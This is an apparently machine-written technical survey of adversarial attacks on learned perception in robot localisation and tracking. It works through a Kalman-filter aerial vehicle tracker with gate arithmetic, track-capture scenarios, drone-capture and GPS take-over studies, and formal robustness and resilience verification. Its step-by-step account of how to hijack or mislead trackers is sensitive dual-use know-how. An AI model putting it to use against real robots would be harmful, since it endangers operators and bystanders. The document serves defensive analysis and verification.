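# Runtime Monitors and Redundant Estimators for Robots That Localise and Track with Learned Perception

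## How a robot turns camera images into a position estimate

State estimation means inferring quantities such as position and velocity from noisy measurements over time. Robots use it for localisation, which is estimating their own position, such as where a drone is inside a hall, and for tracking, which is estimating the position of something else, such as a car that an aircraft's camera follows along a road. For both tasks, many robots now rely on learned perception, in which a neural network turns each camera image into detections or position measurements. A state estimator, often a Kalman filter, then combines those measurements with a model of how the robot or tracked object moves.

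The filter smooths out the network's ordinary errors, but its position estimate still depends on the network's output, so anyone who can fool the network has a way to mislead the robot. Engineers therefore add safeguards. Runtime monitors check the running system against a stated condition and raise an alarm when the condition fails. Redundant estimators compute the same state from different sensors or by different methods.

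In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) describe a drone that estimates its position at high speed. Their team from Delft used it to win an autonomous racing competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The drone carries a single camera and an inertial measurement unit, which measures acceleration and rotation. The camera takes 90 images a second, and a network marks the pixels that belong to the square frames the drone has to fly through. Conventional geometry then finds the corners of each frame. The drone has a map of the frames, so it can calculate its own position from the corners. An extended Kalman filter (a version for motion that does not follow linear equations) combines that position with the inertial data.

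Inertial data alone is not enough, because small errors in acceleration add up to a growing error in position, called drift. One remedy is to have a network detect landmarks whose positions are on the map, so that the filter can use each detection to correct the position estimate. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) reports that this approach dominated competitions such as the 2019 AlphaPilot Challenge.

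### An aerial vehicle tracker

The best-documented tracking system here follows road vehicles in video from an aircraft. Zhou and Maskell (2019) built its detector in *Detecting and Tracking Small Moving Objects in Wide Area Motion Imagery*. In *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2020) joined that detector to a Kalman filter for a single vehicle and attacked the combined tracker. In *Formal Verification of Robustness and Resilience of Learning-Enabled State Estimation Systems*, a preprint revised in 2024, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) formally analysed the same tracker and proposed safeguards for it.

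The footage comes from a six-camera rig that covered about 35 square kilometres at 1.25 frames a second. Each stitched image measures 12,000 by 10,000 pixels, at roughly half a metre per pixel, and a vehicle fills an area of less than 10 by 10 pixels. A car at 50 km/h moves about 11 metres, or 20 pixels, between frames. That is at least twice its length in the image, so its outlines in successive frames do not overlap.

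A vehicle that appears as a grey blob of under a hundred pixels looks much like the rest of the scene, so a detector that relies on appearance alone produces many false alarms. The detector therefore looks for movement. It aligns several earlier frames with the current one to cancel the aircraft's motion, takes their median as the static background, and subtracts that from the current frame. Zhou and Maskell set the difference threshold very low so that the detector would miss few vehicles, but this also lets in many spurious blobs caused by imperfect alignment, changes in light, and tall buildings that seem to shift as the aircraft moves.

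Two convolutional networks (neural networks suited to images) then refine the result. The classification network takes the same 21 by 21 pixel window from the current frame and the three frames before it, and predicts whether the window contains a moving vehicle. Where one blob may cover several vehicles, or several blobs lie close together, a regression network takes a larger, 45 by 45 pixel window and returns a coarse 15 by 15 map whose peaks mark the vehicles' centres.

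On the full images of the test video, Zhou and Maskell measured a precision of 0.941 and a recall of 0.891. Precision is the share of reported detections that match a real moving vehicle, and recall is the share of real moving vehicles that the detector reports. So even without an attacker, the detector misses about one moving vehicle in nine in a given frame. Any filter that follows this detector has to keep working despite these missed detections.

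### Predicting and correcting

*A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* (Kalman, 1960) introduced the filter. At each time step $k$, here one frame, the filter stores a state $s_k$ and a covariance $P_k$. The state lists the quantities to estimate, which for the tracked car are two position coordinates and two velocity components. The covariance is a matrix that expresses how uncertain the estimate is. Its diagonal holds the variance of each quantity, and its other entries record how the errors in each pair of quantities vary together. For example, if the position estimate is too far ahead, the velocity estimate is probably too high as well.

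The filter first predicts, before it has used the new image:

$$\hat{s}_k = F s_{k-1}, \qquad \hat{P}_k = F P_{k-1} F^{T} + Q$$

The matrix $F$ is the motion model. In the aerial tracker, it assumes nearly constant velocity, so it adds one frame's worth of velocity to the position and leaves the velocity unchanged. Drivers brake and turn, and the process noise $Q$ accounts for this by adding uncertainty at every step. Sun and colleagues scale it with a setting of 3, which allows the velocity to vary by about 3 pixels per frame between consecutive frames.

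When a measurement $z_k$ arrives, the filter compares it with the prediction:

$$y_k = z_k - H\hat{s}_k, \qquad S_k = H\hat{P}_k H^{T} + R$$

The matrix $H$ picks out the part of the state that the camera can measure, in this case the position. The difference $y_k$ is the innovation, the gap between the measured position and the predicted one. Its expected spread is the innovation covariance $S_k$, the sum of the uncertainty in the prediction and the measurement noise $R$. The tracker's setting for $R$ is 5, a standard deviation of 5 pixels along each axis. The correction follows:

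$$K_k = \hat{P}_k H^{T} S_k^{-1}, \qquad s_k = \hat{s}_k + K_k y_k, \qquad P_k = (I - K_k H)\hat{P}_k$$

The gain $K_k$ determines how far the innovation moves the estimate, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The more uncertain the prediction is relative to the sensor noise, the larger the gain and the closer the estimate is to the measurement.

With the published settings, an operator starts the track by hand with zero velocity and a wide initial uncertainty of 30 pixels in position and 20 pixels per frame in velocity. The position gain at the first detection is 0.98, so the estimate moves almost all the way to the measurement. If detections keep arriving, the gain settles near 0.67 for position and 0.35 for velocity, and the innovation then has an expected standard deviation of about 8.6 pixels on each axis. Suppose the car is heading east at 20 pixels per frame and the last estimate put it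 at $x = 1000$, so the filter predicts 1020. A detection at 1026 gives an innovation of 6, which moves the position estimate to about 1024 and raises the velocity estimate to about 22.

The measurement $z_k$ does not appear in the formulas for $S_k$, $K_k$ or $P_k$. In this tracker, where the noise settings are fixed, the filter's reported uncertainty therefore depends on whether it accepted a detection, not on whether the detection was right. This matters a good deal for security, because accepting a false position shrinks the covariance exactly as much as accepting a true one.

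### Choosing a detection

So far $z_k$ has been a single measurement, but an aerial image contains many vehicles, and something has to settle which detection belongs to the car on the track. Bar-Shalom, Daum and Huang (2009), in *The probabilistic data association filter*, call this selection data association. They distinguish soft decisions from hard ones, which commit to a single best hypothesis. The aerial tracker makes a hard decision. It takes the detection nearest to the predicted position and computes its Mahalanobis distance, which is the length of the innovation measured in units of its expected spread:

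$$D_k = \sqrt{y_k^{T} S_k^{-1} y_k}$$

The filter accepts the detection if $D_k \le 2$. The square of $D_k$ is the normalised innovation squared, on which many monitors rely. The region where $D_k \le 2$ is called the gate. For a track that has settled, the gate is a circle with a radius of about 17 pixels, or 9 metres on the ground. This is fairly tight, since the tracker would discard 14 per cent of the car's own detections even if the filter's model were exactly right and its errors Gaussian.

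If no detection falls inside the gate, the filter skips the correction and continues on prediction alone, which is called coasting. The predicted covariance grows with each coasting step, and the gate grows with it. With these settings, the radius goes from 17 pixels to 25 after one missed frame and to 34 after two, when the gate covers almost four times its original area. The gate needs to grow because the car may have turned or braked in the meantime, and a gate that stayed small would then lose it permanently. But a wider gate also takes in more of the surrounding traffic. Sun and colleagues stop the track once the total variance passes a fixed limit, because the search region can otherwise become unreasonably large.

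The distance test can accept a detection of the wrong object because it measures only closeness to the predicted position. A car in the next lane, 15 pixels to the side, has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.7 and would pass. This normally does no harm, since the tracker picks the target's own detection, which is closer. If that detection is missing, the tracker uses the other car's instead.

The racing drone has its own version of both steps. Its association problem is to decide which detected corner is which corner on the map, and it considers only candidates within 100 pixels of where the current estimate would place them. Bahnam and colleagues then gate the resulting position. The filter accepts it if

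$$\lVert x_{\text{filter}} - x_{\text{camera}} \rVert^2 < 16\, N_c^2\, \mathrm{tr}(P_{\text{pos}})$$

where $N_c$ is the number of corners and $\mathrm{tr}(P_{\text{pos}})$ is the total variance of the filter's position estimate. With four corners the limit is 16 times the filter's own position uncertainty, so at an uncertainty of 5 centimetres a camera position 80 centimetres away would still get through. The allowance also widens as the corners become more numerous, presumably because a position that rests on many corners is less likely to be a fluke. That is sensible against random errors. Whether it is sensible against someone who can choose the errors is another matter.

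### What the attacker can change

Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which make chosen errors possible. An adversarial example is an input $x_2$ that is very similar to another input $x_1$, but the network labels $x_1$ correctly and gives $x_2$ a different label. Sun and colleagues require that $\lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert_p \le \epsilon$ for some small $\epsilon$, where the double bars denote a measure of the total change to the pixels. For the aerial tracker, $x_1$ might be a patch of road with a car on it and $x_2$ a nearly identical patch in which the network finds no car.

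A threat model states what an attacker can do. Sun and colleagues assume an attacker who can intercept images before they reach the perception unit and alter them to a limited degree. Huang and colleagues give a more detailed model, in which the attacker makes the network miss vehicles, and they measure the attacker's effort by the size of the change to the image. Their attacker can also read the filter's parameters, $F$, $H$, $Q$ and $R$, and can therefore work out where the filter's next gate will be and how wide. The attacker cannot write to the filter's state or gain, and has to act through the images.

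This assumes an attacker with a lot of knowledge and rather little access. Huang and colleagues also exclude attacks that shift a detection without erasing it, arguing that existing control methods already guard against biased measurements. That seems optimistic as a general rule, since a shifted detection that stays inside the gate enters the update like any other.

Attacks and faults both reach the filter as bad measurements, but an attacker can choose when to act and can supply a false measurement that falls just within the filter's gate. Electrical interference, a fault, does neither. It corrupted between 8 and 75 per cent of the images on ten of the racing drone's flights, and the drone still completed its two laps on a flight with half of its images damaged. The network found no frames in the damaged parts, so the filter relied on prediction until the next good image corrected its estimate.

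### Detecting, resisting and acting

The safeguards differ in how they handle a bad measurement. A runtime monitor detects it. The monitor that Huang and colleagues propose raises an alarm when the filter's position uncertainty increases from one frame to the next, but it does not change the track itself. Joint Kalman filters resist bad measurements by tracking the target's neighbours as well as the target and dividing the detections among them, so that a detection that fits a neighbour's track better is not assigned to the target. Redundant estimators provide two estimates of the same position to compare. If these disagree by more than their uncertainties allow, at least one is wrong, although the disagreement alone does not show which. The comparison is also of little use if both estimates depend on the same fooled network. This would be a common-mode failure, in which a single cause makes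 supposedly independent components fail together.

An override is any step that stops a suspect measurement from determining the estimate or the robot's behaviour, such as discarding the measurement or landing the drone.

The racing drone has a single mechanism that combines several of these functions. Hard manoeuvres pushed its accelerometer past its 16 g limit, after which the readings became erratic and the position estimate diverged. Bahnam and colleagues therefore had the drone compute a second acceleration value from a model of its rotors and air resistance. When the two values differ by more than 22 m/s², the filter uses the modelled one. The model supplies the redundant estimate, the threshold is the monitor, and the switch is the override. With one of the team's controllers, two of four flights crashed without this correction, and all three flights with it succeeded. Seven flights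 are too few to quantify the benefit, and the failures came from an overloaded sensor, not an adversary.

The safeguards around the network are separate from work on the network itself, which uses formal verification, systematic testing and defences against adversarial examples to make the network harder to fool. The safeguards are designed on the assumption that it will sometimes be fooled anyway.

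## How attacks on perception reach the position estimate

An attacker can alter an image in many ways, but the filter works only with the positions that the network reports. Perception errors therefore fall into five groups, according to what reaches the filter: nothing, a displaced measurement, a false extra object, a wrong label, or a wrong place match. The calculations use the car from the previous section, which drives east at 20 pixels per frame. Its track has settled, and the filter predicts $x = 1020$.

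### One cycle with each kind of error

If the network misses the car, the filter relies on its prediction alone. The estimate stays at 1020 with a velocity of 20, which is correct as long as the car keeps its speed. Most of the problems in later frames come from the larger covariance.

If the network now reports the car at 1035, 15 pixels too far ahead, the Mahalanobis distance is 1.7 and the filter accepts the detection. The position estimate moves to 1030 and the velocity estimate to 25, so the next prediction is 1055 when the car is really at 1040. If the network is right again in that frame, its detection still falls inside the gate, and the correction cuts the error to 5 pixels. The error from a single displaced measurement fades within a few frames, but if every detection lies 15 pixels ahead, the estimate settles 15 pixels ahead with the correct velocity, and the innovations return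 to their usual size. A sudden displacement of 20 pixels would fail the gate, and the filter would treat it as a missed detection.

A false extra object affects this tracker only if it lies closer to the prediction than the car's own detection does. With the published noise settings, the car's own detection lies more than 10 pixels from the prediction in about half of all frames, so the tracker would use a false detection 10 pixels away about half the time. It then acts as a displaced measurement. In a tracker that follows many objects and opens tracks automatically, a false object can also start a new track.

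With a wrong label, the reported position is accurate but belongs to another object. The filter handles this error as it would a displacement equal to the gap between the two objects, but from the next frame on, the other object keeps moving like a real vehicle and supplying plausible measurements. An attacker may be able to cause this error without altering the images. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) describes an attack in which an object moves so that the tracker transfers an identity from one object to another. It distinguishes this from tracker hijacking, where the attacker suppresses the true detection and fabricates others nearby. *Label Hijacking in Track Consensus-Based Distributed Multi-Target Tracking* (2026) considers an attacker who controls the communication of some sensors in a network that shares tracks. The attack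 transfers the victim's label to an impostor, such as a drone, which the network then tracks as the victim.

Attacks on perception can disrupt localisation by causing a robot to match its camera image to the wrong place. In visual place recognition, a network condenses the image into a list of numbers called a descriptor, and the robot looks for the most similar descriptor in a database of known places. Li and Shang (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation*, attacked systems that compress the descriptor by product quantisation, which splits it into parts and replaces each part with the nearest entry from a fixed list. A small change to the descriptor can therefore produce a different code if it moves a part closer to another entry. The attacker knows the network and the lists but may change each pixel only slightly. Given the altered images,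 the systems retrieved unrelated places, and localisation became substantially worse in both controlled and real-world environments.

The size of such an error does not depend on how far the robot has moved, because two consecutive matches can lie at opposite ends of the map. A filter with a tight gate would discard the distant match, but the robot in the system that Li and Shang describe takes the coordinates of the best match directly as its position. A gate would also help least when the robot's position is already uncertain, which is when it most needs place recognition. Li and Shang cite a 2022 attack by Ikram and colleagues on visual SLAM, in which a robot builds a map while locating itself on it. That attack exploited places that look alike and caused severe failures of both tracking and mapping.

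### How missed detections widen the gate

While the aerial tracker coasts, each predicted covariance becomes the starting point for the next prediction. Along one axis, let $p$ be the predicted variance of the position, $v$ that of the velocity, and $c$ their covariance. With a time step of one frame and the published noise settings, a skipped update gives

$$p' = p + 2c + v + 3, \qquad c' = c + v + 4.5, \qquad v' = v + 9$$

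A settled track has $p \approx 49.8$, $c \approx 25.9$ and $v \approx 21.8$. After one skipped update, $p'$ is about 126. Adding the measurement noise of 25 gives an innovation variance of 151, and the gate radius is twice its square root, or 24.6 pixels. Repeating the step gives the following values.

| Updates skipped in a row | Gate radius (pixels) | Gate radius on the ground (metres) | Position gain | Velocity gain |
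|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.3 | 9 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 24.6 | 13 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 34.0 | 18 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 45.0 | 24 | 0.95 | 0.26 |

The gate's radius grows faster with each missed detection because uncertainty in velocity adds more to the uncertainty in position the longer the filter relies on that velocity. After three misses, the gate covers almost seven times its original area. The wider gate lets the filter accept detections from further away, and the position gain also rises, so the filter follows those detections more closely.

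Suppose a second car follows the target at the same speed, 30 pixels or about 16 metres behind, and the attacker hides the target for three frames. The second car's Mahalanobis distance is 3.5 in the first frame and 2.4 in the second, and the filter rejects it both times. In the third frame the gap is still 30 pixels, but the Mahalanobis distance has fallen to 1.8 and the filter accepts the wrong car. The position estimate jumps back by 27 pixels and the velocity estimate drops from 20 to 11.

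The attack can stop at this point. The filter has accepted a detection, so it shrinks its gate to about 18 pixels. The next prediction lies 6 pixels from the second car and 36 pixels from the target, so although the target is visible again, its detection falls well outside the gate. In the following frames the track settles on the second car.

A closer neighbour can capture the track permanently after a single miss, depending on its direction of travel. Suppose the filter once accepts the car from the previous section, 15 pixels to the side. The estimate moves 10 pixels sideways and picks up a sideways velocity of about 5 pixels per frame, so the next prediction lies 15 pixels to the side. If both cars travel in the same direction, the neighbour will be almost exactly there. The target also reappears inside the gate, but the neighbour is nearer to the prediction, so the track stays with the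 neighbour. If the neighbour is oncoming, the two cars move 40 pixels apart before the next frame. Only the target is then inside the gate, and the filter returns to within 5 pixels of it.

Huang and colleagues observed such a recovery when they attacked the aerial tracker at one time step. The tracker accepted a vehicle in the opposite lane, but four steps later it was back on the target. They explain that one false update could disturb the velocity estimate but not reverse its direction, so the prediction kept moving with the target.

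In another of their scenes, the attacker hid three detections and then a fourth, at nearly twice the effort. The deviation grew only a little because the tracker could choose only among vehicles inside the gate. They conclude that even an attacker with unlimited power can cause only a bounded deviation at a given step. The bound holds for one step but not for the whole track, because the gate moves with the estimate and widens with every miss.

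### Testing the network and the tracker together

Sun and colleagues asked whether the rest of the system can compensate for a fooled network, and whether the interaction between network and filter adds uncertainty. They used DeepConcolic, a testing tool that searches for inputs on which a neural network fails, to produce altered images in which the detector missed the vehicle. In early trials, the tracker was more sensitive to consecutive misses, so they defined each test by its starting frame $s$ and the number $k$ of successive frames to alter. They ran these tests on tracks of up to 30 frames, with $s$ from 5 to 20 and $k$ from 1 to 4.

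Some of the altered images pulled the track away from the vehicle. In other cases the network failed but the track returned to its original course, so the system as a whole tolerated the failure. The outcome also depended on where along the track the misses occurred. On one track, altering frames 5 and 6 caused a larger deviation than altering frames 11 and 12.

The other, less intuitive finding is that on one track, hiding the vehicle in frames 9 and 10 produced a larger deviation than hiding it in frames 9, 10 and 11. Three failures would score worse than two in a test of the network alone. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to uncertainty from the components other than the networks. The gate calculation suggests how this can happen, because what the filter accepts depends on which vehicles are near the prediction, and the traffic has changed one frame later.

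The evidence consists of individual tracks, which show that both capture and recovery occur. It gives no overall rate for either, so how often they occur in ordinary traffic is still unknown. That frequency would depend heavily on traffic density.

### Attacks on other trackers

Erasing detections works much less well against a common type of tracker for self-driving cars. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) studied a tracker that gives each object its own Kalman filter and matches detections to tracks by how much their bounding boxes overlap. At 30 frames per second, the recommended configuration keeps a track for 60 frames without a detection and starts a new one after 6 consecutive detections. An attacker would therefore have to hide an object for 60 consecutive frames to be sure of removing it from the tracker's output.

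Jia and colleagues made the detector miss the true box and report a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker matched the false box to the existing track, which gave the track a false velocity. When the detector recovered, the real object no longer overlapped its old track. That track could then persist for up to 2 seconds without a matching object, while the real object went untracked for 0.2 seconds. The false track lasted this long because the tracker keeps unmatched tracks to tolerate missed detections.

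On 20 driving clips, this attack needed 2 to 3 frames on average and succeeded in nearly all cases when 3 frames were altered. Erasure alone succeeded in at most 25 per cent of cases within the 60-frame limit. The gap fits the filter arithmetic, because overlap between boxes does not depend on the covariance. Coasting therefore does not make this tracker accept more distant objects, although it does in the aerial tracker. The success rates are weaker evidence, because Jia and colleagues chose the clips by hand from a random sample of 100 and altered recorded video without trying the attack on a road.

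*Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2022) physically tested an attack on Siamese trackers, which compare the appearance of the selected object with a region of each new image and do not estimate its velocity. The attack projected light patterns onto surfaces in the scene to draw the tracker's box away from the object. Its average success rate was 95.5 per cent on recorded test videos, 91.1 per cent in a driving simulator, and between 80.8 and 89 per cent in the real world, depending on whether the attackers prepared the patterns in advance. The attack typically took 0.3 to 3 seconds.

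The real-world figures come from 27 attacks with prepared patterns and 22 with patterns computed on the spot. About half of the failures with prepared patterns occurred because other light, such as tail lights, washed out the projection. Muller and colleagues also report that their attack gets past a Kalman filter added as a defence. They judge that such a filter would easily stop an earlier attack because that attack moved the box at random. A filter is good at rejecting motion that no real object would make, but poor at rejecting false motion that looks smooth.

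Recent work on attacking drones has moved from making the tracker lose its target to controlling the drone's movement. A drone that follows a person or vehicle by camera moves to keep the target's box centred and at its original size. If the tracker reports a box that is too small, the drone flies closer. *FlyTrap* (2025) exploits this. It argues that making the tracker lose its target disrupts the drone only temporarily, since an operator can select the target again. The study showed that an attacker who draws the drone closer can capture it with a net or make it crash into the target. The filter receives a displaced measurement, but the displacement is in the box's size, which stands in for distance.

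*Banshee* (2026) uses sound to disturb the gimbal, the motorised mount that steadies a camera, so that the tracker can link its track to a nearby object. The error arises in the tracker's motion prediction, so even a detector that worked perfectly in every frame would not prevent it. A tracker that predicts motion in the image projects the target along its previous course, but when the camera jerks, everything in the image shifts at once. Another object may then be closer to the predicted position than the target is. Trackers that rely on appearance are also somewhat vulnerable, because they search near the last known position and penalise distant candidates.

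### When the filter damps an error and when it amplifies one

A short formula connects these cases. Let $e$ be the error that an attack has already caused in the predicted position, and $\delta$ the displacement of the measurement that the filter now accepts. After the correction, the error is

$$e' = (1 - K)\,e + K\delta$$

where $K$ is the position gain. An honest measurement has $\delta = 0$, so in a settled aerial track each accepted one removes two thirds of the error in the predicted position. After three skipped updates, however, $K$ is 0.95 and a false measurement determines almost the whole estimate. The formula holds only for measurements that pass the gate. An honest measurement that fails it corrects nothing.

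The best evidence of how false measurements shift the position estimate over time comes from a study of GPS attacks, in which no network was fooled. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) examines the localisation software of Baidu Apollo, a self-driving system. The software uses a filter to combine satellite positioning (GPS), inertial sensors and LiDAR, a laser scanner whose readings it matches to a map. The attacker sends false GPS signals, which reach the filter as displaced measurements. For each 10-second window of a four-minute recorded drive, the researchers searched for the false positions that would push the estimate furthest sideways.

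In 76 per cent of the windows, even this worst case stayed below 0.895 metres, the deviation needed to drive the car off a local road. The filter's outlier test let the first false position move the estimate by at most 6 centimetres. Five LiDAR positions then pulled the estimate back before the next GPS reading arrived. With noise-free simulated sensors, the worst deviation in any window was under 8 centimetres.

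But in 14 per cent of the windows from the real drive, the deviation exceeded 2 metres and grew exponentially. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. Once the false GPS positions have pulled the estimate far enough from the truth, the outlier test begins to reject the correct LiDAR positions, leaving little to counteract the false signal. Take-over was strongly associated with large uncertainty in the filter's state at the start and large reported uncertainty in the LiDAR position. An attack designed to exploit such periods, if it could last two minutes and used the best settings for each drive, moved the estimate off the road in at least 97 per cent of attempts on each of six recorded drives. With settings chosen in advance, the rate was 84.2 per cent.

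The aerial tracker loses its target in much the same way. Missed detections make the filter uncertain, so it accepts a measurement of the wrong car with a gain close to one. The gate then narrows around that car and excludes the target. A filter damps a perception error if its uncertainty is low when the error arrives and correct measurements keep passing the gate afterwards. It amplifies the error if its uncertainty is already high and the false measurement is consistent enough with real motion to agree with the next prediction. An attacker who can only hide detections can still make the filter uncertain, and in dense traffic a neighbouring car will often supply a plausible false measurement.

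## Robustness and resilience as measures of a tracker under attack

A few attacked tracks are weak evidence about the tracker as a whole. To compare designs, an engineer needs to quantify the worst an attacker can do. Sun and colleagues took a step towards this by defining reliability for the aerial tracker. They set a limit $\epsilon_0$ on how much the attacker may change the images and a limit $E$ on how far the attacked track may differ from the original. The tracker is reliable on a given sequence of images if no attack within $\epsilon_0$ makes the track differ by more than $E$.

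The result depends on how one measures the difference between two tracks. Sun and colleagues list four options: the sum, the mean and the maximum of the distances between the two positions at every step, and the number of steps at which the distance exceeds a threshold. These measures can rank attacks differently. A track that jumps 40 pixels away for one frame and then returns has the same sum as a track that runs 2 pixels off for 20 frames, but its maximum is 20 times as large.

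Later work reversed the problem by fixing the deviation the operator can tolerate and looking for the smallest attack that causes a larger one. *Practical Verification of Neural Network Enabled State Estimation System for Robotics* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) did this for robustness alone. The longer article by Huang and colleagues (*Neurocomputing*, April 2024) added resilience.

### The two definitions

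Let $\rho$ be the original path, meaning the sequence of states that the filter goes through without an attack, and let $\tilde\rho$ be the path under attack. The track runs from step 0 to step $e$, and the attacker acts between steps $l$ and $u$. At step $k$ the two paths are in the states $\rho_k$ and $\tilde\rho_k$, and $dist(\rho_k, \tilde\rho_k)$ is the straight-line distance between their positions. Adding these distances up over the whole track gives the accumulated deviation:

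$$dist^{0,e}(\rho,\tilde\rho) = \sum_{k=0}^{e} dist(\rho_k,\tilde\rho_k)$$

The attacker's effort, which Huang and colleagues call the payoff, is the size of the change to the images. Write $\varphi(\tilde\rho_{k-1},\tilde\rho_k)$ for the effort that moves the filter from one state to the next along the attacked path. The total is

$$\varphi^{l,u}(\tilde\rho) = \sum_{k=l+1}^{u} \varphi(\tilde\rho_{k-1},\tilde\rho_k)$$

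Robustness is then the solution of

$$\min_{\tilde\rho}\ \varphi^{l,u}(\tilde\rho) \quad \text{subject to} \quad dist^{0,e}(\rho,\tilde\rho) > \epsilon_{\text{robustness}}$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{robustness}}$ is the tolerance for the accumulated deviation. The value is the cost of the cheapest attack that exceeds the tolerance, so a higher number is better. If no attack exceeds it, the value is infinite. The link to the earlier definition is simple. As long as both use the summed distance and the same measure of image change, a tracker is reliable under a budget $\epsilon_0$ exactly when its robustness is greater than $\epsilon_0$.

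Resilience concerns recovery. It uses the peak deviation,

$$dist^{max} = \max_{t \in [l,u]} dist^{t,t}(\rho,\tilde\rho)$$

where $dist^{t,t}$ is the deviation at the single step $t$. The resilience of the tracker is the solution of

$$\min_{\tilde\rho}\ dist^{max} \quad \text{subject to} \quad dist^{e,e}(\rho,\tilde\rho) > \epsilon_{\text{resilience}}$$

The constraint selects the tracks that are still off course at the last step, and the value is the smallest peak among them. The formula does not include the attacker's effort, so a tracker could have high resilience and still fail under an attack that takes very little effort, provided that the attack produces a large peak.

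Both definitions compare the attacked track with the tracker's own output without an attack, not with the car's true position. An attack that doesn't change the output therefore counts as harmless, even if the tracker loses the car. Huang and colleagues also point out that recovery could be defined more loosely, for example as a return to any acceptable path rather than to the original one.

### From the filter to a tree of tracks

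To solve these problems, Huang and colleagues model the tracker as a labelled transition system, a set of states with labelled steps between them. Each state is the filter's estimate and its covariance, and each step is one frame. The filter's arithmetic is deterministic, so the next state depends only on which detection the filter uses. Each state therefore has one possible next state for each detection inside the gate, plus one for a skipped update.

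They extend the standard model with costs and an order. Because the tracker always uses the detection nearest to its prediction, an attacker who wants it to use the third nearest has to hide the two nearer ones. Suppose the gate contains three detections, which cost 3, 2 and 5 to hide, from nearest to furthest. The filter uses the nearest at no cost to the attacker, the second at a cost of 3, and the third at a cost of 3 + 2 = 5. To make it skip the update, the attacker has to hide all three, which costs 10.

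The algorithm first runs the tracker without an attack and takes the state just before the attack as the root of a tree. It lists the detections near the predicted position, computes the state that would follow from each, and records the cost. It repeats this from every new state until the attack window ends. It then extends each branch to the end of the track without further interference, because the final deviation is unknown until then.

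The algorithm then separates the tracks that exceed the tolerance from those that do not. For robustness, the optimum is the lowest cost in the first group. Huang and colleagues also select a representative track from the second group, the one with the highest cost below the optimum. For resilience, they do the same with peak deviation in place of cost. The verification question is whether the optimum exceeds a user-chosen threshold.

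The written definition adds up the attacker's effort, but the algorithm also divides the sum by $u - l$, the length of the attack window. This division can reverse the ranking of two attacks only if their windows differ in length. For example, an attack with a total effort of 6 over a window of length 1 ranks below one with a total of 20 over a window of length 4 when efforts are summed, but above it when they are averaged (6 against 5). Elsewhere in the article, Huang and colleagues describe the payoff as the total perturbation, which would support using the sum.

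### Why the search is hard

Huang and colleagues prove that the robustness problem is NP-complete. A proposed attack is easy to check by adding up its costs and deviations, but no known algorithm can find one in every case without its running time growing very rapidly with the size of the problem.

For the hard part, they show that any algorithm for computing robustness would also solve the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete. In their version, a buyer chooses among $n$ items. Item $i$ costs $v_i$ and supplies a capacity $g_i$, and the buyer wants the cheapest selection with a total capacity above a demand $W$. The proof turns each item into a time step with two possible states, buying the item or leaving it. Entering the first state adds $v_i$ to the attack's cost and $g_i$ to the deviation, while entering the second adds nothing to either. With $W$ as the tolerance, the cheapest successful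 attack corresponds to the buyer's cheapest selection.

A small example shows why there is no obvious shortcut to finding the successful attack that takes the least effort. Suppose attacks on three frames take 3, 4 and 5 units of effort and cause deviations of 50, 60 and 90, with a tolerance of 100. The best attack uses the first two frames, for a total effort of 7, even though the third frame gives the most deviation per unit of effort. Every successful attack that includes the third frame takes at least 8.

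The article's abstract extends the claim to resilience, but the argument for this is weaker. Huang and colleagues note that resilience is a min-max problem and cite a proof that constrained min-max optimisation is hard in general. This special case seems to be easy, though, at least if the input is an explicit list of states and transitions. One can delete every state whose deviation is above some level and check whether the tracker can still reach an end state in which it has not recovered. Repeating this for different levels quickly finds the smallest peak deviation on any route to such an end state. This method does not work for the robustness problem, because accumulated deviation depends on the entire route to a state.

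For the aerial tracker, the distinction has little practical effect because the list of states is itself very long. The algorithm stores each state once, so its running time is proportional to the number of nodes in the tree, but the tree grows exponentially with the length of the attack. In the scene that Huang and colleagues publish in full, three attacked steps produce 17 tracks, or about 2.6 branches per step. At that rate, ten steps would produce about 13,000 tracks and twenty steps about 160 million. Their analysis runs offline, and they leave a faster method for use during operation to future work.

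### One scene with 17 tracks

In the published scene, the tracker follows one car for 20 steps (0 to 19), with an attack at steps 6, 7 and 8. The tolerance is 120 pixels for the accumulated deviation, an average of 6 pixels per step, and 1 pixel for the final deviation. These are the results for every track in the tree, in order of cost. Track 12 is the original.

| Track | Attack cost | Accumulated deviation | Peak deviation | Final deviation |
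|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 3.10 | 24.75 | 14.53 | 0.01 |
| 11 | 6.81 | 530.24 | 53.65 | 53.65 |
| 9 | 9.91 | 115.58 | 26.05 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 10.62 | 20.54 | 14.53 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 11.65 | 5467.95 | 936.98 | 936.98 |
| 14 | 11.72 | 38.89 | 22.83 | 0.01 |
| 17 | 11.82 | 2430.17 | 220.95 | 210.13 |
| 6 | 12.56 | 138.37 | 29.91 | 0.06 |
| 15 | 12.61 | 5462.11 | 936.97 | 936.97 |
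| 3 | 12.63 | 7.23 | 4.42 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 13.27 | 50.95 | 29.91 | 0.01 |
| 13 | 18.53 | 58.47 | 27.44 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 19.44 | 103.17 | 26.62 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 20.01 | 138.59 | 30.51 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 20.15 | 5447.39 | 936.97 | 936.97 |
| 1 | 20.32 | 529.99 | 53.65 | 53.65 |

Eight of the 16 attacked tracks exceed the accumulated tolerance. Of these, track 11 has the smallest attack, at 6.81, which is the tracker's robustness in this scene. Among the tracks that stay within the tolerance under attacks smaller than 6.81, track 10 has the largest attack, at 3.10, which is the representative value. Six tracks have not recovered by the last step. The smallest peak among them is 53.65, which is the resilience value. The largest peak below it from which the tracker does recover is 30.51, on track 5.

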